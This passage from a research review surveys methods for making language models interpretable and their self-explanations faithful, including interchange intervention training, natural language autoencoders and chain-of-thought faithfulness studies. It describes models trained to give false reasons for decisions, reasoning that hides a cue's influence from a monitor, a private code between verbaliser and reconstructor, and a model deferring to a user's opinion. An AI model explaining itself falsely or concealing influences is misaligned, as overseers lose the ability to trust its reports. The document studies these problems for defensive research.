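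The study also shows that differences in circuit size depend on what is counted. The pruned models' circuits contained about three to nine times fewer weights than the original's, but only because pruning had removed weights everywhere. Gao and colleagues counted edges, so some of their sixteenfold difference could have a similar cause. This probably doesn't explain all of it, because the replication counted nodes and still found smaller circuits on most tasks. Zhang hypothesises that a network can organise its computation around sparsity during training, whereas later pruning only removes weights from a computation that is already organised. Nobody has yet tested this by training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from scratch.

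Circuits can shrink when a network's behaviour hardly changes. Suppose three inputs each connect to three outputs with a weight of 1, which makes nine connections. Adding one unit that sums the inputs and passes the result to every output produces the same outputs with six connections. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to trained language models, replacing weight matrices with the product of two sparse matrices. When the replacements predicted text equally well, the circuits from this method needed fewer connections than those from other methods of dividing up a dense model. A smaller circuit can therefore come from a better description of an existing computation, so researchers need to describe the model trained to be interpretable and the ordinary model in the same way before they attribute a difference in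 circuit size to training.

### Rewarding internals for their causal effects

Sparsity limits how complicated a network can be but doesn't specify what any part should do. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced a more direct method called interchange intervention training. Developers write a simple program for the task, assign each of its variables to a group of units in the network, and train the network to respond to interventions as the program would. The legibility loss is

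R(θ) = Σ Loss(C(b, s), N(b, s))

The sum covers pairs of inputs, a base b and a source s. N(b, s) is the network's output when it runs on b but one group of units takes the values those units had on s. C(b, s) is the program's output when it runs on b but the variable assigned to those units takes the value it had on s. If developers assign a variable to a display channel, swapping that channel leaves the network's output unchanged, so the network fails to match the program whenever the swap should change the output.

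Their smallest example is a network that should return "true" only when both of its inputs are true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, it computes

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

and returns "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1 is positive. It is right for all four possible inputs. The program has one variable for each input, and Geiger and colleagues assigned the first variable to h₁ and the second to h₂.

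Now let the base be (false, true) and the source (true, false), and swap the first variable. The program takes "true" from the source and already has "true" from the base, so it returns "true". The network takes h₁ = 0.45 from the source and keeps h₂ = 0.5 from the base. The total is 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05, so it returns "false". The network's output had depended on the small contribution that each unit gets from the other input, which the swap removed.

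One training step on this swap raised the two main weights to about 0.50 and 0.55 and slightly changed the last step of the calculation. The total after the swap became about 0.13, so the network returned "true". The network matched the program on 26 of the 32 possible swaps before the training step and on all 32 afterwards. In this case, the legibility loss changed the network's internals without changing its answers to the four ordinary inputs.

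A larger experiment used images that each contain four handwritten digits. The top left digit indicates which of the other three is the answer. The test images put digits in positions where they had never appeared during training. Geiger and colleagues compared their method with a loss that only made each digit readable from the assigned units, using a small classifier trained to identify it. They also tried ordinary training on extra images made by pasting digits into new positions.

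| Training | Correct answers, test | Swaps matched, training data | Swaps matched, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 88.80% | 20.60% |
| Readable digits | 0.00% | 89.35% | 20.50% |
| Pasted images | 90.90% | 98.90% | 92.00% |
| Interchange interventions | 93.93% | 99.00% | 94.85% |

Making the digits readable had almost no effect on how the network used them. This is close to a direct test of the display hypothesis, which seems right for the loss that made the digits readable. The test figures exaggerate the difference between this network and the one trained on swaps, because a network that gets every test image wrong can't respond correctly to many swaps. On the training data, the readable-digits network matched the program about ten percentage points less often.

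The benefit also depended on Geiger and colleagues allowing swaps between positions, which let the network receive a digit's internal values in a place where it had never seen that digit. Without these swaps, test accuracy was 0.09%. Pasting digits into the images provided similar information and worked nearly as well, so most of the gain in accuracy may have come from the new combinations of digits and positions, and not from intervening on the network's internal values.

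An experiment on comparing sentences better separates accuracy from causal structure. Training on extra sentences gave perfect accuracy, but the network matched few of the program's responses to swaps. Interchange intervention training gave nearly perfect results on both measures when the assigned units were in the middle or later layers, so it produced the intended causal structure with about the same accuracy.

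The method worked less well on a third task, in which a network had to follow commands to move around a grid. When the commands required longer sequences of actions than any in training, the network gave the right sequence 10.20% of the time and matched the program on 4.75% of swaps. The method also requires developers to know a suitable program in advance, and they usually don't know one for the abilities of a large language model.

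Another limitation is that the loss tests only the units that developers have assigned to a variable. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that other units can still affect the output. For example, suppose a network should compute 3x + 2, and developers assign the variable 3x to a unit a. The network could also have units p = x and q = −x, and return a + p + q + 2. Normally p and q cancel, so replacing a's value with one from another run always gives the right result. But if x is 1 and p takes its value from a run where x is 5, the output is 3 + 5 − 1 + 2 = 9 instead of 5.

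To prevent this, Gupta and colleagues added a second loss that also swaps the unassigned components and penalises any change in the output. Some components that should have been irrelevant had large effects in networks trained with the original method, but much smaller effects when the second loss was added. This loss constrains the network only on inputs like those in training, and an unassigned component can still contribute a constant amount to the output.

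Swaps can also activate dormant pathways, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) demonstrates for several common interventions. A network trained on swaps could in principle use one pathway for ordinary inputs and another for swapped ones. For instance, a program could return 2x when m equals x and 2m when it doesn't. Every swap of m gives 2m, as intended, but the program computes its ordinary answers from x. Only an intervention on the steps inside the program would reveal this.

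Networks trained with the stricter loss have known circuits, so Gupta and colleagues used them to test methods for finding circuits. A method that removes connections one at a time was clearly better at finding the true circuit than one that learns an on-off switch for each node. The second method is related to the pruning that found a circuit for the nonsense task.

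## Experiments that train models to report on their own decisions

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the total, another determined that the last digit was 5, and together they produced 95. The researchers then asked the model how it had reached the answer, and it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The model had not used this schoolbook method, which it had probably learned from explanations that people had written.

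Other models also add in unfamiliar ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, and propose that the models add by combining two helices. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a model that works out several remainders in parallel. For 6 + 8, it finds that the total leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 2, and 4 when divided by 5 or by 10.

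Haiku wrote its explanation after the answer, so the explanation can't have caused the answer. A developer could make the explanation accurate by training the model to describe its parallel routes, which wouldn't have to change how it adds. Training it to add by carrying would also make the explanation accurate, but by changing how it adds. Researchers who train a model's reports therefore need to check both whether the reports became more accurate and whether the model's decisions changed.

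### Training models to give the wrong reason

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) chose both the rule a model should follow and the reason it should give. They fine-tuned 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each input listed ten fields, and a randomly generated decision tree determined the correct decision from one to four of them.

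A third of the models learned only the decisions. Another third learned to add a true explanation after each decision, and the rest learned to add a false one, based on a second rule that used none of the real rule's fields. For example, a model that based its decisions on whether logging was off might write "yes, because tool access is enabled".

When the training text contains an explanation, the loss for one example is

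−log p(y | x) − log p(z | x, y)

Here x is the input, y is the decision and z is the explanation. The first part is lowest when y follows the real rule, and the second is lowest when z matches the training text, whichever rule that text describes. Neither part measures whether z describes how the model reached y, so gradient descent can lower both even when the explanation is false.

Zhong and colleagues kept only models that made the right decision on more than 95% of validation inputs, so the models in the last group followed one rule while giving reasons from another. Building these models showed that developers can train a decision rule and its stated reason separately, and that accurate decisions are no evidence that the stated reason is the real one.

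They then tested whether the explanations helped another AI system predict the models' decisions. The system saw ten of a model's decisions, wrote down a rule and used it to predict further decisions. In some versions it also saw the model's explanations or the results of an interpretability tool. Relevance patching, the best of these tools, uses gradients to estimate how much each field contributed to a decision. The table gives the share of decisions the system predicted correctly.

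| Information available | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Decisions and the model's explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Decisions and relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

True explanations helped the predictor more than any tool did. False ones lowered its accuracy slightly, by less than the margin of error, but still misled it. The rules it wrote mentioned the false fields 21.8% of the time, compared with 15.2% expected by chance.

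Most of the other tools gave no reliable benefit, and Zhong and colleagues traced this to what the tools measure. The logit lens reads intermediate activations as if they were the model's final ones. The field being scored accounted for 47% of the variation in its scores, and whether the rule used that field accounted for only another 2%. For relevance patching, the same two factors accounted for 3% and 56%.

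*Pando* does not directly measure whether learning to explain changed how the models decided. Each model had its own random rule, so no two models differed only in their explanation training. Its results give some indirect evidence that the false explanations stayed separate from the decisions. With relevance patching, the predictor identified the fields in the real rule almost as well for models that gave false explanations as for models with no explanation training (75.6 and 78.4 out of 100).

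### Explaining a frozen model

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) froze the model they wanted to explain and fine-tuned a separate explainer, which started as either a copy of that model or a different model. The frozen model's decisions could not change, so there was no need to measure them again. But fine-tuning did change the explainer's own behaviour, so an explainer that started as a copy describes the model as it was before fine-tuning.

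The explainers learned from the results of experiments. In one task, Li and colleagues ran a model on "Paris is the capital of" but replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the answer would change, and to what. In another, it had to predict whether and how removing a hint would change the answer to a multiple-choice question. The table shows how often each explainer got the whole prediction right.

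| Explained model | Explainer | Replaced activations | Removed hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 64.0% | 62.7% |
| Qwen | Llama | 54.1% | 14.6% |
| Llama | Llama | 48.6% | 18.2% |
| Llama | Qwen | 41.7% | 33.1% |

Li and colleagues call a model's advantage in explaining itself "privileged access". Qwen and Llama both had it when predicting the effect of replacing activations. With the hints, Qwen predicted Llama's answers better than Llama's own copy did, so general ability mattered more. But each explainer still did better on its own model than on the other, which would be hard to explain if one model were just easier to predict.

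An explainer can have privileged access without inspecting the computation. When Li and colleagues withheld the replacement activation, the copies still predicted 59.9% of Qwen's results and 45.2% of Llama's, more than the other model predicted with the activation. Roughly half of the copies' advantage therefore came from something other than the activation, perhaps from sharing the explained model's knowledge and tendencies.

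Similar internal representations seem to be enough for this access, even when the explainer is a different model from the one it explains. In a third task, Li and colleagues had explainers describe what an activation responds to and scored how well the descriptions predicted when it would be strong. On ordinary text, a copy of Llama 3.1 8B scored 49.7 out of 100 and the closely related Llama 3 8B scored 49.3, but Qwen scored 21.1.

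The training was still necessary. Before it, Qwen predicted in only 0.4% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer. Li and colleagues had chosen the questions so that removing it changed the answer in about half the cases.

### Reporting learned preferences

In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), by contrast, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues trained the same model to make decisions and to report on them. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on the choices of 100 imaginary people, each of whom chose between two options of one kind, such as condos. Each person had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each of five attributes and chose the option with the higher weighted total.

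With two attributes, for instance, someone might give ceiling height a weight of 80 and floor area a weight of −40. A condo that scores 0.9 for height and 0.8 for area gets 80 × 0.9 − 40 × 0.8 = 40. A condo that scores 0.5 for height and 0.1 for area gets 36, so this person would choose the first. The models received 50 choices by each person but never the weights.

Plunkett and colleagues used 5,000 new choices to estimate how heavily each model weighed each attribute. They then asked the model to report these weights in separate conversations, so it could not infer them from its earlier choices. The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Reports from the original models, which had not learned these preferences, correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos doesn't explain the result.

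They then fine-tuned the models to report the weights of 50 of the imaginary people and tested them on the other 50. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also improved the models' reports about preferences they had before any of this fine-tuning. This is good evidence that models can learn to give more accurate reports in general, though Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models use introspection to do this.

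The effect on the decisions is less clear. The second round of fine-tuning updated the same models that made the choices, so it could have changed their preferences. Plunkett and colleagues describe collecting new reports for this round but no new choices, so the higher correlations may compare new reports with old decisions. Suppose a model gives ceiling height a weight of 40 and learns to report 40, but the training also shifts the weight it uses to 60. Its report would match the old choices perfectly even though it no longer described how the model chooses.

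### Training explanations to match the effect of a word

More recent studies train models to name the parts of the input that affect their answers. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) had two sizes of the Tulu 2 model classify short texts. They hid one word at a time and recorded how much the probability of the model's answer fell. They then trained the model to give the word with the largest effect as its explanation, such as "hate" in "I hate waking up early".

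Each explanation named a word, and it passed the test if hiding that word changed the model's answer. On judging the sentiment of tweets, training on explanations raised the pass rate from 12.0% to 30.0% in the smaller model and from 14.0% to 25.5% in the larger one. These final rates are better than they look because often no single word decides the answer, and even the explanations used for training passed only 34.2% and 30.4% of the time. Training on correct classifications instead of explanations left the pass rates almost unchanged, at 12.6% and 14.1%.

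The form of the explanation affected how well the gains transferred to new tasks. When the larger model learned to name the important word in tweets, its pass rate also rose by 7.2 points on judging whether one sentence follows from another and by 4.4 points on sorting news by topic. Models that learned to delete or replace the word mostly didn't improve on new tasks. Within a task, learning one form of explanation often helped with the others.

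Doi and colleagues measured the models' accuracy again after training and report no significant drop, but their figures include some large ones. The larger model's accuracy at comparing sentences fell from 81.4% to between 65.3% and 70.3%, depending on the form of explanation it was trained to give. After training on one of the forms, its accuracy at sorting news fell from 81.5% to 59.7%. The training rewarded only explanations and some general instruction-following, yet the classifications changed considerably.

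The pass rates are harder to interpret because training may make a model's answers less stable. Hiding a word would then change the answers more often, so the same explanations would pass more often. Hiding random words before and after training would help rule this out.

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) used a reward that also penalises a model for naming irrelevant words. They inserted a word into a question, such as "secretly" in "Jordan secretly stayed late at the office". The model's explanation earned the reward if it mentioned an inserted word that had changed the answer, or left out one that had not.

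One experiment measured success as the correlation between whether a word changed the model's answer and whether the model mentioned it. Half of the words in the data had changed the answer. If a model mentioned 75% of those and 25% of the others, the correlation would be 0.5. Reinforcement learning raised the correlation from near zero to 0.536 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.404 for Qwen3 8B.

Training models to recognise an influence on their decisions did not teach them to disclose it. Cheah and colleagues also fine-tuned models to answer yes or no when asked whether the word had changed their decision. This raised the correlation between their answers and the truth to more than 0.5, but the models still did not mention the influential words when they explained their decisions.

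The gains from reinforcement learning carried over to new datasets but hardly at all to new kinds of influence. After training on inserted words, Llama had a correlation of only 0.178 on hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". Qwen showed no comparable transfer, and training on hints didn't help either model with inserted words.

Cheah and colleagues recorded which words influenced the original model and kept using those labels as training changed it. They did not measure how much the models' decisions changed, and they acknowledge that some of the gain may have come from decisions shifting to match the labels rather than from better disclosure. Such a shift would change the computation, but not in the way they intended. Counterfactual simulation training takes a related approach to the reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

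### Translating activations into text

All these methods need someone to know the right explanation, or at least to be able to check it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed that requirement. They trained one copy of a language model, the verbaliser, to describe an activation in words. A second copy, the reconstructor, had to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training minimises

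E‖h − AR(AV(h))‖²

Here h is the original activation, AV(h) is the verbaliser's description, and AR turns that description back into an activation. The model that supplies h stays frozen, as in the experiments by Li and colleagues.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare the reconstruction's error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If the average guess has a squared error of 10 and the reconstruction has an error of 3, the description captures 70% of the variation. Their autoencoders for three Claude models captured 60 to 80%.

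The loss does not require the description to be readable or true. To keep it readable, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of the text that came before each activation, then penalised the verbaliser for straying too far from the style of those summaries. In early experiments without the summaries, some descriptions became garbled even as the reconstructions improved.

The researchers tested some descriptions by editing them and checking whether the model's output changed to match. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit". The researchers replaced the words about rabbits with words about mice, rebuilt an activation from the original description and another from the edited one, and added the difference to the model's activations. This changed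 the rhyme as intended about half the time.

Another experiment is more convincing because the edit did not mention the answer it was meant to produce. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the model almost always gave one. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and adjusted the activation to match, odd answers became more common than after a random adjustment.

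The descriptions also helped researchers find a fault in the training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt, and the descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply. This led researchers to search the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated replies. Auditors now commonly use these autoencoders before a model's release, according to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

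But the descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred across neighbouring words. Readers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they have no similar record of what the model was thinking.

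### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (October 2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction is the wrong test of an explanation. They imagine a description with two parts. The first is that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the activation is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to rebuild the activation, in which case someone could delete the second, or replace it with a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, without making the reconstruction worse.

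Models A and B from the discussion of mediation both compute m = x, but Model A returns 2m and Model B returns 2x. The description "m is 3, and the answer depends on it" is true only of Model A, but a reconstructor can use it to recover m perfectly in both models. The loss compares activations, which are the same in both models, so it can't reward the verbaliser for correctly describing how each model uses them.

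Šekrst and Geld contrast this with an earlier Anthropic experiment that asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers replaced the model's feature for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This suggests that the Texas feature contributed to the original answer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which might suggest that reconstruction rewards true claims. Šekrst and Geld reply that the claims in this test were all about the text, not about the model's thinking. Deleting false claims on a related subject also did more harm than deleting unrelated ones, as expected if the reconstructor needed only something close to the right topic. If training penalised false claims, they should have become rarer,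 but their rate stayed roughly flat.

The objection holds for the reconstruction score, but the rhyme and reward experiments don't rely on that score. Like the Dallas experiment, they test what the model does when the activation is changed. Šekrst and Geld accept that these results show a causal connection, but not that the activation is a "belief" about rewards, since a representation of the instructions could have the same effect. Only the causal connection matters for deciding whether an activation lies on the output pathway. Cases are harder to judge when auditors have only the description, such as when they suspect that the model is hiding a goal.

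Other results support the distinction between identifying an activation and describing it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a similar method that Chalnev developed independently. Its descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes were better at classifying the same activations. Chalnev took the high score as evidence that the reconstruction worked, not that the descriptions were good.

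*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested individual claims by replacing each with a false alternative. In a publicly released autoencoder for a Qwen model, only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims noticeably affected the reconstruction. The true figure is probably higher, because the test often misses information that the activation contains. The overall reconstruction was still good (0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so it seems to have depended mostly on the general subject.

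Dingeto also trained small autoencoders on artificial stories and market scenes whose facts were all known. In every run with standard training, the two copies, the verbaliser and the reconstructor, developed a private code. For example, the verbaliser could write "red" whenever an object was blue, and the reconstructor could learn to interpret "red" as blue. When Dingeto substituted an independently trained reconstructor, the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%.

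Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in their autoencoders, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected the reconstruction. But a code like the one in the example could survive both changes, since "crimson" and "rouge" could still stand for blue. Dingeto's codes arose in a much simpler setting, so they may not occur in Anthropic's systems, but the paraphrasing test doesn't rule them out.

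Changing the reconstruction target may reduce false claims. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained the verbaliser to write descriptions that narrow the range of possible activations, rather than descriptions that lead to a single best guess. This limited the growth in false claims during training in Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models. The change does not address Šekrst and Geld's objection, because the target is still the activation rather than what the model does with it.

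Dingeto's remedy is to train the model that supplies the activations, using a legibility loss that rewards it for keeping chosen facts where a simple linear probe can read them. In the artificial setting, new verbalisers then stated those facts correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared. In Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, new probes could read the chosen words reliably, but a new verbaliser stated them correctly only 44 to 46% of the time.

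The extra loss barely affected either model's ability to predict text. This could mean that the models already used the facts and learned to store them more clearly, or that they learned to keep a readable copy they never used. Dingeto tests whether a claim is true of the activation, but not whether the model's later computation depends on the information the claim describes. In the two-unit model from the discussion of gradient descent, storing the facts in the unit that doesn't affect the answer would satisfy the extra loss completely.

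## Experiments that train the reasoning written before an answer

Unlike a report written after the answer, a chain of thought can be a step in producing the answer, because the model has access to both the question and its own reasoning when it writes the answer. But the answer may also not depend on the reasoning. For example, the model may settle on "B" while reading the question, then write three paragraphs of argument that have no effect on its answer.

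Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured both paths by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". Let x be the plain question and xₕ the question with the hint, and let c and cₕ be the reasoning the model writes for each. If P is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = E[P(xₕ, c) − P(x, c)]

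indirect effect = E[P(x, cₕ) − P(x, c)]

The direct effect is how much the hint changes the probability of the hinted answer when the model answers from reasoning it wrote without the hint. The indirect effect is how much that probability changes when the model isn't given the hint but answers from reasoning it wrote with it. Suppose the probability is 0.10 with neither the hint nor the reasoning written with it, 0.30 with only the hint, and 0.45 with only that reasoning. The direct effect is then 0.20 and the indirect effect 0.35.

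Zaman and Srivastava focused on reasoning that didn't mention the hint, which many researchers count as unfaithful. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The hint therefore affected answers partly through reasoning that didn't mention it, perhaps because that reasoning argued for B. However, some of the reasoning probably did mention the hint, because the language model that checked for mentions missed about two thirds of them.

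A reader would see an argument for B but not what prompted it. Training could therefore try to make the reasoning show more of what influenced the answer, or to make the answer depend more on the reasoning, but achieving one doesn't guarantee the other.

### Editing the reasoning

Researchers can edit a model's written reasoning and let the model continue from there. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, put an error into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. They counted how often the model followed the error to a wrong answer.

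| Questions | Model's usual accuracy | Errors that reached the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BBH (harder reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The errors in the school maths problems were wrong numbers or operations, while those in the other two sets were false statements, so the kind of error might have explained the pattern. Jia and Mu tested this by putting false statements in school maths problems and wrong numbers in a harder arithmetic task. The errors carried through to the answer in 6.5% of cases in school maths and 64.5% in the harder task, which suggests that difficulty mattered much more than the kind of error.

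A low rate doesn't show that the model ignored its reasoning. The model kept writing after the altered step, so it could have redone the calculation in new text and taken the answer from there. It could also have noticed the error, which requires reading it. Jia and Mu tried to separate silent bypassing from explicit correction, but their automated judge classed between 4.0% and 89.2% of the recovered answers as silent, depending on its instructions. They also found that a model trained specifically for reasoning carried fewer errors into its answers. It may have depended less on its reasoning or checked it more carefully.

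In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) intervened on activations as well as text. They gave models facts about made-up names and asked questions that required two to six lookups in a row. To test a step, they changed one fact so that the step led to a different name, then ran the model on the changed facts. They took the activations at the point where the model wrote the new name and copied them into the original run. They counted the test as a success only if the final answer changed to the one the new name implied.

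When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane pasted activations for a different name into Qwen3-4B's reasoning, the answer changed as predicted for 76.9% of steps, compared with about 11% when they pasted the activations somewhere irrelevant. Editing the name in the text changed the answer as predicted in 88.2% of cases. They conclude that text editing overstates how much the answer depends on the stated steps. But they pasted activations at only one layer, so later words could still have picked up the original name from earlier layers. Even pasting the changed fact into the question worked only 83% of the time, so part of the gap may arise because pasting activations is a weaker intervention than editing text.

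Their results complicate the pattern with question difficulty. In Qwen3-4B, the share of steps that mattered stayed between 75% and 79% whether a question needed two lookups or six. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, it fell from 68.4% with two lookups to 29.7% with six. One possible explanation is that Jia and Mu's measure reflects both how much the model depends on the text and whether it can recover from an error there. An error is more likely to reach the answer when the model can't work out the answer another way, which happens more often on hard questions.

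Deleting reasoning also disrupts the format of a model's output, which can itself change the model's decisions. *Why2Speak (2026)* studies models that decide whether to intervene in a situation, and finds that cutting their reasoning short changed many decisions. Replacing the deleted part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more decisions, so the disrupted format caused much of the effect. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved decisions back towards the original ones, which suggests that the content had a modest effect of its own.

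A comparison with no reasoning at all is also hard to set up, because models may reason in writing even when asked only for the answer. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, prevented this by starting the answer for the model and stopping its output after a few words. For the most accurate of their 36 models, chain of thought raised accuracy by 2.7 percentage points over only asking for the answer, but by 16.0 points over forcing it in this way.

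The opposite mistake is also possible. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed one sentence at a time from Kimi-K2.5's reasoning on maths problems, and its answers changed only 1.4% of the time. Yet its accuracy was 96% with reasoning and 2% without. This could mean that the remaining sentences make up for the missing one, as attention heads do in GPT-2's name task. But without reasoning, the model also scored 3% at judging whether reviews were positive or negative, where guessing would get about half right. It probably failed to give usable answers, although Basu and Chakraborty tried several prompts to rule this out.

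### How training changes the dependence

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied the effect of training in a setting where they controlled everything. They trained small transformers on chains of arithmetic such as

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The arithmetic wraps around at 97, so the answer, −1, becomes 96. The middle expression is the reasoning. A model could calculate the answer from it or directly from the question. If someone changes the 18 in the reasoning to 30, a model that uses the reasoning answers 11, while one that skips it still answers 96.

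On error-free data, a model can get every answer right by using either the reasoning or the question alone, so the loss is the same for either method. But the models learned to use the reasoning. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards simpler rules, since answering from the reasoning takes one operation instead of two. When they made the questions harder, the models kept using the reasoning even when it contained more errors, as expected if this explanation is right.

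The researchers replaced some numbers in the training data with random ones but kept the final answers correct for the original question. When 1% of the questions and 10% of the reasoning steps contained errors, the question was a more reliable basis for the answer than the reasoning. The models first learned to use the reasoning. Later they combined it with the question and became very uncertain when the two disagreed, and by the end they mostly ignored the reasoning. The training loss fell throughout, so a developer who watched only the loss would have seen steady improvement.

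*Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2026) reports a similar divergence in models that learn to replace written steps with hidden activations. During one part of training, GPT-2's accuracy on a connection-tracing task rose from 72.8% to 90.6%. But when an edit to the question changed the correct answer, the share of previously correct predictions that changed with it fell from 69.5% to 28.3%.

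Reinforcement learning can have the same effect on larger models. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 40 tasks and rewarded only correct answers. They measured its dependence on the reasoning with

CIR = (1/T) Σₖ D(pₖ, p_T)

Here T is the number of tokens in the reasoning, pₖ is the probability the model gives its final answer after the first k tokens, and D measures how far apart two probabilities are. If the model is as sure of its answer before the reasoning as after it, CIR is zero.

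CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. The model was also trained to answer directly, to test whether it needed to reason. On tasks where CIR ended low and another model couldn't recover the answer from the reasoning, direct answering worked about as well. On the remaining tasks, training with reasoning gave accuracy about 18 percentage points higher. The reward improved answers on the first group of tasks without encouraging the model to use its written reasoning.

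Training before reinforcement learning also mattered. On eight tasks where CIR had been close to zero, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 64 examples of a stronger model's reasoning, without the answers. After reinforcement learning, CIR reached about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without the examples, and accuracy was also higher. This looks like a real change in how the model reaches its answers, although the examples also taught it how to solve the tasks.

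*Of Chains and Gains (2026)* describes a test of whether reinforcement learning improves a model's answers by improving the reasoning it writes first. Researchers give the trained model's reasoning to the original model and have it answer. If the original model scored 60% with its own reasoning and 70% with the trained model's, the text would account for 10 points of improvement. If both models were given the same reasoning and the trained model still scored higher, that difference would be improvement that doesn't come through the text.

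### Counterfactual simulation training

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward reasoning that helps someone predict what the model would do if the question changed. In their main experiments, the change is the removal of a cue, such as a professor's opinion or a fake answer key. The method has five steps:

1. Insert a cue into a question, and keep the version without the cue for comparison.
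2. Have the model reason about and answer both versions.
3. Give a second language model, the simulator, the question with the cue and the model's reasoning and answer, and ask it to predict the answer without the cue. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right.
4. If the prediction is wrong, have an untrained copy of the model rewrite the reasoning to state the cue's influence. Allow up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
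5. Train the model to write the faithful reasoning and avoid the unfaithful reasoning, then return to step 2 for up to six rounds.

Leaving out a small constant, the loss for one question is

L = −R log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − 0.4R log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x))

Here r⁺ and y⁺ are the reasoning and answer in the faithful example, and r⁻ and y⁻ are those in the unfaithful one. The weight R is larger when reading the reasoning changes whether the simulator's prediction is correct. To check this, Hase and Potts also run an answer-only simulator, which never sees the reasoning.

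The loss doesn't penalise the model for following a cue. The model can keep deferring to professors as long as its reasoning mentions this, and the reasoning should not mention deference that didn't occur.

They trained gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, and treated the simulator as a monitor that flags answers influenced by a cue. Its score is the square root of the product of recall and specificity. Recall is the share of influenced answers that it flags, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it does not flag. A monitor that never flags an answer has perfect specificity but scores zero because its recall is zero.

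The monitor's score rose by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions about logic, ethics and law. On SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, recall rose from 12% to 87% while false alarms stayed below 3%. In one ethics question, someone asks whether it was unacceptable to eat their husband's last doughnut, and adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, the model's reasoning mentioned that opinion but justified the answer "no" by calling the act minor, without acknowledging that the opinion had influenced the answer. After training, the reasoning began with arguments that the act was unacceptable, followed by "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective".

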